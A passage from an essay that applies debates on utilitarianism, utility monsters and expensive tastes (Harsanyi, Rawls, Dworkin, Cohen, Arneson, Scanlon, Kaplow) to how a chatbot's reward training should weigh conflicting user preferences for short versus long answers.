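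Developers could instead cap how much any one person's preference counts. With a cap of 10, the single user loses by 198 to 10, while the 40 still win because their gaps of 6 are below the cap. But the cap also applies in genuine emergencies, so a user whose life depended on getting B would lose to six people with a mild preference for A.

It also matters whether the bound applies to misery as well as happiness. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention the function 1 − e^(−w), where w is a person's well-being. Its value never rises above 1 but drops to about −402 when w is −6, so a being with an enormous capacity for suffering would still outweigh nearly everyone else.

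Giving priority to people who are worse off is a stronger option, since many people find it attractive for reasons unrelated to monsters. Suppose the value of someone's well-being is its square root, so that each further unit adds less. If the single user starts at 100 and giving B would take the other 99 from 4 down to 2, he has to gain about 4,500 before B wins, compared with 198 on the simple sum. The threshold is higher, but a large enough gain still meets it. And if he starts at 0 while the others drop from 100 to 98, a gain of 99 is enough, so the priority rule gives a badly off monster more power. Like Rawls's rule, it also requires developers to know how well off each user is.

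A utilitarian can also accept the conclusion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human lives. If we cannot imagine the monster's gains, we may be reacting to much smaller ones. In the chatbot case, the conclusion is not very shocking, because ninety-nine people put up with a format they mildly dislike so that one person avoids a loss about a hundred times as large as any of theirs. People who accept this may still object if the same user's preferences decide how the model answers every question.

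That suggests keeping the sum but limiting how much anyone can lose by it. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe training rules that maximize total welfare subject to a bound on the harm to each individual. In the 60/40 example, always giving B leaves each of the 60 worse off by 1 than a coin toss between the two answers. If developers capped that loss at 0.5, the model could give B at most 75 percent of the time. The average user would then gain 0.3 relative to the coin toss, compared with 0.6 without the cap. The 75 percent limit would hold even if one of B's supporters had a gap of a million. Of the modifications considered here, this one limits a monster's influence the most, but developers who adopt it accept that total benefit is not all that matters.

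### Digital minds

The reply that people don't differ very much may fail for other kinds of mind. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider software that is conscious or has preferences that matter morally. Such minds might run thousands of times faster than a human brain, and so experience many years in one calendar year, or have pleasures that don't fade with repetition. Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", partly because "utility monster" sounds like an insult.

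They write that a simple utilitarian view would require us to give all our resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out if it were no longer useful. They find a compromise more attractive, such as giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. Total well-being would be almost as high as if super-beneficiaries got everything, and humans might also do very well, given how much wealth digital minds could create.

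Part of their case is that digital minds could be very numerous, because software is easy to copy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this conflates outweighing humans by number with outweighing them by strength of preference. A million digital minds with ordinary preferences could outvote a hundred people even under one person, one vote. Only a single mind that stood to gain enormously would test whether intensity should count.

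Shulman and Bostrom are more cautious about superhumanly strong preferences than about superhuman pleasures. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by 1,000 leaves her choices the same, so her preferences are strong or weak only relative to one another. We need some further way to compare their strength with that of another person's preferences. We could rescale everyone's utilities to give each being an equal say, which would mostly prevent any being from outweighing others through the strength of its preferences. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital thermostat might then count for as much as a person. Equal say would also ignore the emotions by which we ordinarily judge how badly somebody wants something.

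*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences as fully as possible. The machine starts out uncertain what these preferences are and learns about them from human behaviour. A digital mind's own preferences would count only if humans cared about them. This would keep digital monsters out of the sum, but it wouldn't help against a human user with a gap of 199, because it only restricts whose preferences count.

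### Preferences to leave out of the sum

So far every preference has counted, whatever it was for. Suppose 99 users enjoy seeing the model mock one particular person, each with a gap of 2, and she minds it with a gap of 100. The sum favours mockery by 198 to 100. The crowd's combined preferences outweigh hers, as the monster's would, and most of the replies above don't help her.

In a later essay, *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi himself excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. He would still count a malicious person's other preferences.

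Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, and that Russell counts antisocial preferences among the problems for his approach. Envy is hard to separate from ill will. Let a and b be Ann's and Bob's well-being, and suppose Ann's utility is a − e(b − a), where e measures how much it bothers her that Bob is ahead. This equals (1 + e)a − eb, so each unit of well-being that Bob loses raises her utility by e, just as it would if she wished him ill. Excluding all preferences of this form would remove much of people's ordinary desire for status as well as their cruelty.

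In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin instead drew the line between personal preferences, which concern what people enjoy or have themselves, and external preferences, which concern what other people get. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that if the town counts these admirers' preferences, it counts the swimmers twice, and the theatregoers then lose partly because fewer people admire them.

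Dworkin would exclude kind external preferences along with cruel ones. Suppose 20 more people, who never ask this type of question themselves, want the model to give B because they sympathize with blind users. Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences wouldn't remove their preferences, but Dworkin's rule would. His rule protects unpopular users because other people's opinions of them can't strengthen or weaken their claims. But it would also disregard someone's objection to bomb-making instructions on behalf of strangers, so developers would need another reason for refusing to give them.

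Neither exclusion affects the 60 or the 40, who care only about their own answers. A utilitarian can therefore reject some preferences because of their content and still ignore where the rest came from.

The exclusions conflict with the third premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose Ann and Bob hate each other so much that each gains two units of utility for every unit of well-being the other loses. An answer that takes one unit of well-being from each of them leaves each with a net gain of one unit of utility. Both prefer it, so under that premise it is better overall. If developers first exclude the malicious preferences, it is worse overall, because only the lost well-being counts. They can keep the premise only by applying it to people's corrected preferences.

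Harsanyi anticipated some of this in a note to the 1955 paper. He allowed that the premises might refer to the preferences people would have with perfect information and perfect care, or even to those they ought to have by some ethical standard. He conceded that under the second reading, the premises would lose most of their individualistic meaning.

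## The case for leaving the cost with the holder

Utilitarians who leave out malicious preferences still count every other preference by how much its holder stands to gain or lose. Rawls thought justice should not compare people this way. In *Social Unity and Primary Goods* (1982), he imagines two people with equal incomes. One is satisfied with milk, bread and beans, while the other is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. To make them equally satisfied, we would have to give the wine lover a higher income at other people's expense.

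Rawls objected that this treats the wine lover as a passive carrier of desires. Adults help form their tastes and can revise them. People with cheap tastes have presumably adjusted over the years to what they could expect to afford. Rawls argued that it would be unfair for them to have less now so that others could escape the results of "their lack of foresight or self-discipline" (quoted in Cohen 1989, *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*).

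Rawls proposed comparing people by their shares of primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Society must give everyone a fair share of these goods, and each person must then fit their plans to that share. Under this "social division of responsibility", a strong desire does not give a person a claim on others. Rawls compared this principle with religious toleration, which does not depend on how strongly the majority objects to a minority's faith.

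Under Rawls's division of responsibility, officials can avoid some difficult judgments. Kniess (2018), in *A Social Division of Responsibility for Health*, uses it as an alternative to asking which unhealthy choices society could reasonably have expected people to avoid, a test he considers indeterminate. Developers who followed Rawls would likewise not have to judge which users could have helped wanting more, though they would still have to decide what they owe every user.

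But his argument only partly fits the 60 and the 40. Rawls assumed people could roughly foresee what they would get. Someone who learned to value full explanations before chatbots existed could not have adapted her taste to them. The 60 showed no foresight either, since they happen to like what most other users like. Rawls also set aside special medical needs and assumed that everyone's abilities fall within a normal range, so his argument does not cover what developers owe the blind users.

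### Louis and his fair share

Dworkin (1981) made a fuller case in *What Is Equality?*, where he asks how a wealthy man should divide his estate among several children, including one who is blind, a playboy with expensive tastes and a poet with humble needs. If the father wants them to have equal welfare, he will leave extra money to the blind child, which seems right. But he will also leave extra to the playboy, and Dworkin expected most people to resist that.

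Dworkin's main example is Louis, who deliberately cultivates refined tastes until he needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to be as well off as other people. Equality of welfare would require everyone else to help pay for them. In a passage quoted in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, Dworkin supposes that Louis is trying to make his life better. Clayton (2000), in *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, explains that an egalitarian can refuse to make other people pay for this without condemning Louis.

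Louis chose his taste, which is a reason to refuse him, but Dworkin thought it could not be the whole reason. He illustrated this with another character, Jude, who starts out with very modest desires, then reads Hemingway and cultivates a wish to watch bullfights. Jude chose his new taste as freely as Louis did, but he still needs less money than most people to reach the same welfare. If choosing a taste were enough to lose any claim to the money it takes, Jude would have to stay poor. Dworkin would let him have an equal share and spend it on bullfights. Louis's request is different because it would take him above an equal share.

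This explanation requires an idea of a fair share that doesn't depend on welfare. Dworkin argued that even people who want to equalize welfare need one. Suppose Jack and Jill have equal resources, similar health and about the same daily enjoyment. Jack thinks that any active, engaged life is valuable. Jill, persuaded by Nietzsche, thinks that an ordinary life, including hers, has little value. She rates her life much lower than Jack rates his, but that seems no reason to move money from him to her, because their lives are much the same and the difference is in their beliefs about what makes a life good.

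Dworkin suggested that a difference of this kind matters only if one person has more reason for regret. Jill cannot reasonably regret that she lacks supernatural powers or an unfairly large fortune, but she could reasonably regret having less than her fair share. We would then have to know what a fair share is before we could compare how well their lives were going, so we could not use the comparison to work out fair shares.

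One might use equal shares only as a measuring standard, then transfer money until people had equally little to regret. Dworkin replied that if Jill received such a transfer, she would have more than her fair share by that same standard, and Jack could complain that he had less than his.

Louis is a much bigger problem for people who want to equalize welfare than for utilitarians. If he got less welfare from each extra unit of resources, utilitarians would give him fewer. The 40, by contrast, would gain more from B than the 60 would lose, so someone who accepts the argument about Louis can still count their gaps in full. To resist that, Dworkin's followers need his broader claim that the size of a benefit does not settle who has a right to it.

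### An auction on a desert island

Dworkin defined a fair share with a thought experiment. People arrive on a desert island where nobody owns anything. They receive equal purchasing power and bid for everything on the island until nobody would prefer another person's bundle of goods to their own. Dworkin calls this condition the envy test, although it has nothing to do with the emotion.

The bundles can look very unequal. Course notes from Pomona College suggest that a tiny apartment in Manhattan might be worth as much as a large ranch in Wyoming, because so many people want to live in Manhattan. The Mises Institute's *Dworkin*, a libertarian review, quotes Dworkin's measure of what a person takes from society: "how important, in fact, that resource is for others". Louis can have his claret if he outbids other people and goes without something else. Intense preferences therefore affect what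 people get, but their holders pay for them out of budgets equal to everyone else's.

Luck can upset this equality after the auction. Dworkin distinguishes brute luck from option luck, which results from a risk that the person could have avoided. Suppose two people have equal shares and the same chance of losing their houses in an earthquake. One buys insurance and the other spends the money on a trip. If both houses collapse, the one who took the trip has no claim on the other, because she could have bought the same insurance.

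Nobody can buy insurance against a disability they were born with. Dworkin therefore asks how much cover people with equal shares would have bought if they had not known whether they were disabled. The government would tax everyone to pay for the average policy and give the benefit to people who have the disability.

The auction is hard to apply to a single model that treats everyone alike. If all 100 users have the same model, nobody can prefer another user's model to her own. The arrangement therefore passes the envy test whether the model gives A or B, and even if it ignores the 40 on every question. Clayton notes that Dworkin considered the test insufficient because some arbitrary divisions also pass it. The closest equivalent to the auction would be to give each user an equal amount of influence to divide among many questions.

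If we measure cost by other people's losses, the majority has the expensive taste, because the 40 lose a total of 240 points if A is given, while the 60 lose only 120 if B is given. Dworkin can avoid this conclusion because in his auction people show how important something is to them by what they bid from equal budgets. Their bids depend on what else they want to buy, so we can't infer how much a user would bid from a gap on one question.

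Hypothetical insurance is easier to apply. Suppose the 40 are blind, and each user must choose a policy for the model before learning whether she can see. She faces the same odds and stakes as Harsanyi's impartial chooser, so she would also choose B. But she already knows her tastes, so she cannot insure against turning out to be a connoisseur.

If only 10 of the 100 users were blind, the same policy would bring an expected gain of 0.6 and an expected loss of 1.8. Users who went by these averages would turn it down, and would buy it only if more than a quarter of users were blind. This illustrates the objection in Pomona College's notes that the average policy may pay too little to meet a disabled person's needs. Users might still buy a policy with a lower premium, such as one that provides descriptions only to screen-reader users. The notes also raise the question of how insurance that nobody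 bought can turn bad brute luck into option luck.

### Tastes that people wish they didn't have

Louis might reply that, whatever he did in the past, he now suffers without claret, just as a disabled person suffers without treatment. Dworkin accepted that some tastes are handicaps, but only the obsessions or cravings that a person wishes he did not have, because they interfere with what he wants to do with his life and cause him frustration or pain when he cannot satisfy them.

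Cohen thinks Dworkin assigns the cost of a taste according to whether the person identifies with it. If he is glad to have the taste, it is one of his ambitions, and he should pay for it like any other. If he wishes he could be rid of it, it is more like an unfortunate circumstance. By this test Louis should pay for his own claret, because he worked hard to become a person who loves it.

A user may crave flattery and wish she didn't. If she chooses the flattering answer every time, her gap will be very large. Dworkin would count her craving as a handicap, but that doesn't mean the model should flatter her more. She would presumably prefer help overcoming the craving.

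A person has to reflect on her desires before she can reject any of them. Cohen objects that some people with cravings have never done this, and that it seems unfair to refuse them help for that reason. More broadly, he argues that people can be glad they have a taste and still regard its price as bad luck.

### How urgent the interest is

In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) gives a separate reason not to go by strength of preference. He asks how we should compare a policy's effects on different people, and calls a standard for doing this subjective if it relies only on their preferences. Scanlon thought that subjective standards lead to very counterintuitive judgments about whose claims are most urgent.

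Scanlon gives the example of a man who would forgo a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man cares more about the monument than about eating well, but it doesn't follow that his claim to other people's help with it is as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat.

To put the man's decent diet ahead of his monument, we have to weight the two interests separately in the utilitarian sum. Giving the man himself a different weight would not change their order. If the monument is worth 10 to him and the diet is worth 5, multiplying both by the same positive weight still leaves the monument worth twice as much. Similarly, a chatbot user could have a strong claim on one question and a weak one on another.

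A defender of preferences might call this paternalistic, since anyone who wanted to help the man could help with what he cares about most. Scanlon can answer that the example concerns what other people owe the man, who is still free to spend his own money on the monument. Scanlon himself thought that we appear to use the objective approach, but that the reasons for doing so seem inconclusive and possibly circular. It would be circular, for example, to call an interest urgent because other people have to help with it, and then say they have to help because it is urgent.

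### The three histories

Dworkin would help the screen-reader users. He counts physical and mental powers among a person's resources, so someone who cannot see has less than an equal share, even if she is happy. Her claim to help doesn't depend on whether she wishes she could stop wanting descriptions, because that test applies to tastes. The help need not be extra weight in training.

Dworkin would not help the connoisseurs, who are in the same position as Louis. He also would not help the users who grew up with full explanations, although they never chose their taste. In a later reply to Cohen, which Clayton summarizes, Dworkin separates causal responsibility (what brought about a disadvantage) from consequential responsibility (who should bear it). These users have little causal responsibility for their taste, but they endorse it and would refuse a pill to remove it, so Dworkin would have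 them bear the disadvantage.

An observation by Amartya Sen gives this some support. *Sovereign Virtue*, Prospect's review of Dworkin's later book, reports Sen's point that men are generally brought up to expect more from life than women, so men need more resources to be equally satisfied. Equalizing satisfaction would therefore favour people who were used to having more. Developers who counted every acquired preference in full could make a similar mistake. But the 40 in the upbringing case learned to see a full explanation as a sign of respect, and the example doesn't imply that they were privileged.

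Scanlon would look instead at what the long answer is for. A blind user who asks how to take a medicine and receives a table her software cannot read aloud may be unable to take the medicine safely. Her claim is urgent, but it would be much weaker if she wanted a longer description of a sunset. A connoisseur who asks about the medicine can learn everything he needs from a short answer, even if he finds it thin.

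Cohen reports that Scanlon thinks it matters only superficially whether a person chose an expensive taste. If someone chose a taste, he might easily not have had it, which suggests it is peripheral to his life. A taste from childhood could be just as peripheral. The users in the upbringing case might have a somewhat stronger claim than the connoisseurs if being spoken to respectfully is an urgent interest, but not simply because they didn't choose their taste.

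### A discount on the gap

None of these philosophers was writing about reward models. Developers could approximate their view by multiplying an expensive preference's gap by a discount, d, before adding it to the total. If they discounted only the gaps of the 40, A's lead in average utility would be

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 × d = 1.2 − 2.4d

| Discount (d) | Gap counted for each of the 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|
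| 1 | 6 | B leads by 1.2 |
| 1/2 | 3 | tie |
| 1/3 | 2 | A leads by 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | A leads by 1.2 |

The result changes from B to A once d falls below one half. For the blind users, Dworkin's followers might leave d at 1, and B would win. For the other two groups they would need a lower value, but they can't get one from his theory. Setting d to 0 seems too harsh, because even Louis gets an equal share. Setting it to 1/3 would count each of the 40 as caring exactly as much as each of the 60.

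Rawls's argument doesn't settle the size of the discount either. As Cohen points out, Rawls started from the idea that people have "some part" in forming their tastes but ended by making them bear the full cost. If developers reduced a user's gap only in proportion to her responsibility for it, the gap of someone who was half responsible would be halved. If this applied to all 40, the result would be a tie.

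The discount can change the result only if it applies to some users and not others. If developers halved all 100 users' gaps on the ground that everyone is responsible for their own ends, B's total would still be twice A's. Developers therefore have to decide which preferences are expensive, and here the 40 users' preferences may qualify only because those users are outnumbered. *Choosing Expensive Tastes* makes a similar point about markets. When many people share a taste, it can become more expensive because demand exceeds supply, or cheaper because producers can work on a larger scale. With a shared model, a preference usually becomes easier to satisfy when more users hold it.

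A fixed discount also loses its effect as gaps grow. With a discount of 0.4, A wins when the 40 have a gap of 6, but B wins when their gap is 8. Keeping Louis to his fair share however his taste developed would require a limit on the total influence of his preferences.

Standard reward training already has much the same effect as a discount. It gives each of the 40 31 percent extra influence, which is what she would have if developers multiplied her gap by about 0.44. But standard training treats all three histories alike, so the blind users lose as much influence as the connoisseurs.

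Suppose 20 of the 40 are blind, 10 are connoisseurs and 10 grew up with long answers. If developers count the blind users in full and ignore the other 20, A and B tie. If they count the other 20 users' gaps at one third, B wins by 0.4, and the connoisseurs get long answers too. When everyone gets the same answer, developers can reduce a connoisseur's influence on the choice, but they cannot make her alone bear the burden of her taste.

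### Why would anyone choose an expensive taste?

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow asks this question in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*. He uses "expensive" in a technical sense, in which a person with an expensive taste needs more resources than other people to be equally well off. Liking costly goods is not enough. Suppose one person likes a good that costs $5 and another likes one that costs $10 but brings twice the benefit. They will be equally well off with the same amount of money, so neither has an expensive taste.

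With a fixed share of resources, anyone who acquires an expensive taste makes herself worse off, so, as Kaplow points out, people have a reason to develop cheap tastes. Partial compensation would weaken that reason without removing it. Even if the government fully equalized welfare, people would only become indifferent between cheap and expensive tastes. The worry that compensation would tempt people to cultivate expensive tastes, as Louis does, therefore looks exaggerated.

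People may still acquire such tastes carelessly, on a whim or by mistake. A defender of compensation might want to insure them against this, but Kaplow notes that people with insurance tend to take fewer precautions. That is a reason for caution about compensating people for accidental tastes, but it has little to do with tastes they cultivate on purpose.

The remaining motive is the one Dworkin attributed to Louis, who wanted a better life. If his life does improve, and welfare includes everything that improves it, his taste may not be expensive in the technical sense. If Louis values something other than welfare, such as refinement for its own sake, he may knowingly accept less welfare to get it, and it would then be odd for him to ask others to make up the difference.

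The connoisseurs could fit either description. Suppose each of them used to get 4 units of welfare from any competent answer. Their new gap of 6 might mean that they have learned to enjoy long answers more, and now get 10 from a long answer and still get 4 from a short one. Or they might have only made themselves harder to please, and still get 4 from a long answer but now get −2 from a short one.

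A person who cared only about her own welfare would have no reason to cultivate the second kind of taste, because getting B would only return her to her original level of welfare. She could have a good reason to cultivate the first kind, especially if developers counted intensity in full. If forty users each raised their gap above 3, the model would switch to B. A utilitarian would welcome this, because the connoisseurs would gain more than the other 60 lost. Dworkin's followers would object that the 60 had the same claim on the model as before, and that the connoisseurs could not reduce that claim by learning to enjoy something else.

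## The case for making good costs that are bad luck

Dworkin would treat the connoisseurs and the users who grew up with full explanations alike, because both are glad to have their taste. That seems unfair to many egalitarians, since only the connoisseurs chose theirs. The philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen both criticized Dworkin on this point in the 1980s. Their view, now called luck egalitarianism, holds that people should not be worse off than others through bad brute luck, but may be worse off through their own choices. In this debate, a disadvantage is *compensable* if other people owe it to the person to make up for it.

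### Equal opportunity for welfare

In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) agrees with Dworkin that equal welfare is a poor ideal. Someone may have less welfare than other people because she gambled and lost, put saving the whales ahead of her own comfort, or cultivated an expensive taste. Arneson thinks that others owe her an equal opportunity for welfare, but that they don't owe her the difference, even if she did nothing wrong.

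He measures a person's welfare by how well her life satisfies the self-interested preferences she would have if she thought clearly and knew all the relevant facts. He also allows for cruder tastes that she can't change, so jug wine may be a better birthday present for her than a volume of Shelley.

To define equal opportunity, Arneson pictures each person at the start of adulthood facing a decision tree. Each choice can lead to several outcomes with different probabilities, each outcome brings new choices, and each complete path has an expected amount of welfare. Two people have equal opportunity if their best paths have the same expected welfare, as do their second-best paths, and so on. Some people are worse at spotting good paths or keeping to them, and Arneson would make up for that too. For example, a guardrail at a cliff edge improves the prospects of an inattentive walker, though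 it does nothing for a careful one.

People can sometimes change their preferences, which affects what others owe them. Arneson suggests compensating people for hard-to-satisfy preferences at least enough that they could reach other people's level by adapting. Suppose a user who grew up with long answers is 6 units worse off than other people when she gets short ones, but could learn to like short answers at a loss of 1 unit. Others would owe her at least that 1 unit, and might not compensate her for the other 5 if she preferred to keep her taste. If she couldn't change it, they would owe her all 6.

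Equal prospects can lead to very unequal lives. Arneson originally claimed that people who start with equal opportunity control any inequality that follows. In a 1995 postscript he called this obviously false, because lightning may strike one of two people standing side by side. He also discusses Brian Barry's example of nurses who secretly shuffle newborn babies between rich and poor families. Every baby then has the same prospects at birth, but the society is still far from just.

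Developers would be acting like the nurses if they tossed a coin once to decide whether the model should always give A or always give B. All 100 users would have an even chance of getting their favourite, but after the toss, either the 60 or the 40 would lose every time. A stricter version of Arneson's ideal rules this out by requiring that people who are as prudent as could reasonably be expected actually end up equally well off. But it also rules out an unequal result from a gamble that both players freely entered.

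### Cohen's access to advantage

Cohen thinks that welfare is only part of what people should have equal access to. He imagines a man whose legs are paralysed and whose arms hurt badly after he moves them. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair without asking how unhappy he was, and would give one even to Tiny Tim, the cheerful disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*. They would also pay for medicine for the man's arms, although he can move them better than most people can.

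The wheelchair compensates for a lack of resources and the medicine for a lack of welfare. Cohen therefore proposes equal access to "advantage", which includes both. He admits he cannot say systematically what counts as an advantage or how to compare people's overall positions.

The blind users are like the man who needs a wheelchair, and on Cohen's view they should get descriptions even if they are happier than everyone else. A user who can read a dense table well but gets a migraine from it is more like the man with painful arms. Cohen argues that Dworkin's theory has no good way to justify helping people like her, because it compensates for lost abilities and not for pain as such.

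To decide whether a disadvantage should be compensated, Cohen asks whether the person could have avoided it and whether she could overcome it now. Like Dworkin, he would not buy Louis his claret, but only because Louis trained himself to need it. They disagree about Paul, who loves photography. Fred loves fishing and can easily afford it, but Paul can't afford photography, and his life is much less pleasant as a result. Under Dworkin's envy test, this is not unfair, because Paul could go fishing as cheaply as Fred does. Cohen would subsidize Paul's photography because Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it.

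Cohen then supposes that fishing is cheap because so many people fish that manufacturers can produce the equipment on a large scale. In that case, Paul is badly off because of what other people happen to want. Dworkin accepts such bad luck as a ground for redistribution when it affects someone's work. In his view, Claude has a claim if he can't find a satisfying occupation because nobody wants to buy what he enjoys making. Cohen finds it absurd to help Claude but not Paul just because Paul's bad luck affects his leisure.

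One objection is that we would have to solve the problem of free will before compensating anyone. Cohen replies that this may be "just tough luck", but he also thinks that choice comes in degrees. The more someone knew about the consequences of a choice, the less she can complain about them. A user who taught herself to like elaborate prose without knowing how chatbots worked would have a better claim to compensation than one who did so knowing that most users wanted short answers.

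### Burdens that people would keep

Scanlon thought it made only a superficial difference whether someone had chosen a taste. Cohen disagrees. He imagines two people with the same expensive interest, which neither can now get rid of. The first chose to develop it, knowing what it would cost. The second picked it up without noticing, or developed it before the price rose unforeseeably. Cohen says that charity might require us to help the first person, but justice requires us to help the second.

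Scanlon's example of religious guilt is harder for Cohen. Some people feel guilty because of their religion, which most of them got from their upbringing. It would still be odd to compensate them for the guilt as bad luck. Cohen responds that people should be compensated for a disadvantage they didn't choose only if they would also choose not to suffer from it. The believer thinks he ought to feel guilty, so he wouldn't choose to be free of the guilt.

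The high price of hearing Alban Berg's music is bad luck for people who love it. They wouldn't give up their taste, but they would gladly do without the price, which is no part of what makes the music good. Users who grew up with long answers are in the same position, because they don't value long answers for being hard to get. Someone who prized long answers because few people received them would have no claim to compensation.

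### The price of steak

Cohen revised his view in a 2004 essay, *Expensive Taste Rides Again*. *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight, 2009) examines that essay with an example about food. Steve and Harry have £10 each, and a steak costs £10 while a hamburger costs £2. Steve gets 10 units of welfare from a steak and 1 from a hamburger, and Harry gets 10 from a hamburger and 1 from a steak. With his £10, Steve can get at most 10 units of welfare, while Harry can get 50.

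Steve once had the same taste as Harry, but he deliberately cultivated a taste for steak and can't change back. If compensation depends on whether he chose the taste, he has no claim. But if steak also cost £2 when he cultivated the taste, and he could not reasonably have foreseen the rise to £10, then he chose to like steak without choosing to have an expensive taste.

Dworkin distinguishes preference luck, or luck in which preferences one has, from price luck, or luck in how much they cost to satisfy. Steve had bad price luck but not bad preference luck, since he got the taste he wanted. Cohen's 2004 essay clarifies that people should be compensated for an expensive taste unless they are responsible for its being expensive. Arneson had already described a similar case, in which two tribes perform traditional ceremonies, one with peyote and the other with a cactus drink, and the price of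 peyote suddenly soars. Arneson thinks the peyote users can ask for a larger subsidy while still identifying fully with their ceremonies.

Compensation can reduce total welfare. Suppose Steve and Harry can buy fractions of a meal, and every meal is as good as the last. To make them equally well off, we would give Steve £16.67 of the £20 and Harry £3.33. Each would then have about 17 units of welfare, and their total would fall from 60 to 33. A utilitarian would instead give Harry all the money, for a total of 100. Luck egalitarians therefore disagree with utilitarians about this case, as well as with Dworkin.

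Cohen's other revision concerns people who chose their taste knowing what it would cost. He distinguishes brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from judgmental tastes, which rest on a judgment that something is valuable. He now thought people should normally be compensated for judgmental tastes, even chosen ones. If someone believes a thing is worth loving, he argued, we can't reasonably expect her not to have learned to love it, and asking her to do without it because of the price means asking her to accept "an alienation from what is deep in" her. Cohen came to see a person's identification with her taste as a reason to help her, while Dworkin saw it as a reason for her to pay for the taste herself.

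This affects the users who would refuse a pill to remove their taste for long answers. In 1989 Cohen said that someone who could now overcome a disadvantage could normally ask only for help overcoming it, so others might offer these users only the pill. But he was uneasy about this, and in the same article he allowed that it might be right to build a concert hall even for people who had turned down free lessons in liking cheaper music. In his 2004 revision he explained this exception by saying that we could not reasonably expect such people to give up a taste they identified with.

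### Is anything left for people to pay for?

If all judgmental tastes are compensable, Cohen can refuse compensation only for brute tastes that people chose, and Knight argues that there are hardly any. He imagines Jerry acquiring a taste for Diet Coke. If Jerry's parents brought him up on it, he didn't choose the taste. If he set out to acquire it, he must have thought it worthwhile in some way. If he took a sip out of curiosity and was hooked, he thought it worth finding out what the drink was like, and he could have avoided the taste only by acting against that judgment. The same is true if he lets dice decide what he drinks, because he values living that way.

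Jerry might also have acted on impulse, without any judgment. Knight thinks penalizing him for that would be even less reasonable, since he never considered behaving differently. That leaves tastes that people could get rid of without losing anything, which are extremely rare. On this reading, Cohen's view is almost the same as equality of welfare, and Louis can claim his claret after all, because he thought it would make his life better. Cohen hints that he would still refuse people who acquired an expensive taste out of snobbery, or who gambled on being able to afford it. Knight finds this puzzling, because snobs and gamblers also act on value judgments.

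Knight would keep Cohen's earlier principle and say that a value judgment may make a person less responsible for her taste. How much less would depend on the case. One person who judges that she ought to love the theatre would be in anguish if she acted against that judgment, while another would hardly mind. Knight's position seems to me more reasonable. The connoisseurs merely "liked the idea" of appreciating elaborate prose, so they could have dropped the project without violating any deep conviction. A scholar who believed that careful, full explanation was a duty would have a better excuse.

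Dworkin made a more general version of the collapse objection against equal opportunity for welfare itself. Whenever people choose a taste, he argued, they do so because of some earlier taste they didn't choose. The connoisseurs, for example, never chose to find refinement attractive. If that makes them blameless, people should be compensated for every expensive taste, and equal opportunity for welfare is the same as equality of welfare.

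Arneson accepts that the two ideals have the same implications if hard determinism is true and prior causes leave us no responsibility for our actions. But defenders of the welfare version deny that the two are equivalent in general. According to Knight, Cohen held that they would still differ in principle even if nobody had chosen any of their tastes. A luck egalitarian would then compensate everyone because nobody was responsible, and would stop compensating everyone if some people turned out to be responsible. One can also hold the connoisseurs responsible for how they acted on their attraction to refinement, even if they never chose to feel it, since they could have looked into the cost before they started practising.

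### Thinking oneself worse off

Dworkin's followers also argue that a person can claim compensation from others only if she believes that she is worse off than they are, all things considered. Someone who loves difficult music usually doesn't believe this about people who are happy with pop songs. She thinks that her life is richer for the music and wouldn't trade places with them, so it would be odd for her to demand money from them on the ground that their lives are better. Defenders of this test value a community whose members justify their demands to one another, and they doubt that people can do this with a comparison they don't believe themselves.

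Steve passes, because he would now prefer to have Harry's taste. The users who grew up with long answers probably fail, because they think their own taste is good and need not think that people who like short answers have better lives.

A person might regret that her taste takes so much to satisfy without regretting her life as a whole, and the test ignores that regret. It can also exclude people whom almost everyone would want to help. Tiny Tim and a blind user may both think their lives are as good as anybody's, but that doesn't seem a good reason to deny him a wheelchair or her a description. The test could include the blind user by counting her belief that the chatbot serves her worse than it serves other people, but then it would no longer exclude the users who grew up with long answers, because they can say the same.

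A person's belief that he deserves no compensation may also be a poor guide to whether others should help him. Cohen discusses a man who suffers because he falsely believes that God has commanded him to. The man can't ask for compensation, since he thinks he deserves to suffer, but Cohen asks whether people who reject his belief should therefore do nothing for him. If the belief is ruining his life, they might at least give him priority for scarce leisure facilities.

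### Price luck in a shared model

The 40 have an expensive preference largely because the 60 outnumber them. They didn't choose the other users' preferences, just as Paul didn't choose how many people fish. They also don't control how much computing power a long answer takes, which affects its price.

A taste can become harder to satisfy after someone has acquired it. Suppose a user teaches herself to love long answers while most other users want them and the model supplies them. A year later the company enters a new market, millions of people who prefer short answers sign up, and the developers make short answers the default. She is now in Steve's position. Unless she could have foreseen the change, luck egalitarians have to regard her loss as bad luck, even though she chose the taste.

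The various views treat the three histories differently if the model gives short answers and the 40 end up worse off than the 60.

| | Blind users | Connoisseurs | Users who grew up with long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Compensate | Don't compensate | Don't compensate |
| Arneson | Compensate | Don't compensate, if they could foresee the cost | Compensate, perhaps only for the cost of adapting |
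| Cohen in 1989 | Compensate, even if they are happy | Don't compensate, if they could foresee the cost | Compensate, perhaps only for the cost of adapting |
| Cohen in 2004 | Compensate, even if they are happy | Compensate, if they think elaborate prose is valuable | Compensate |

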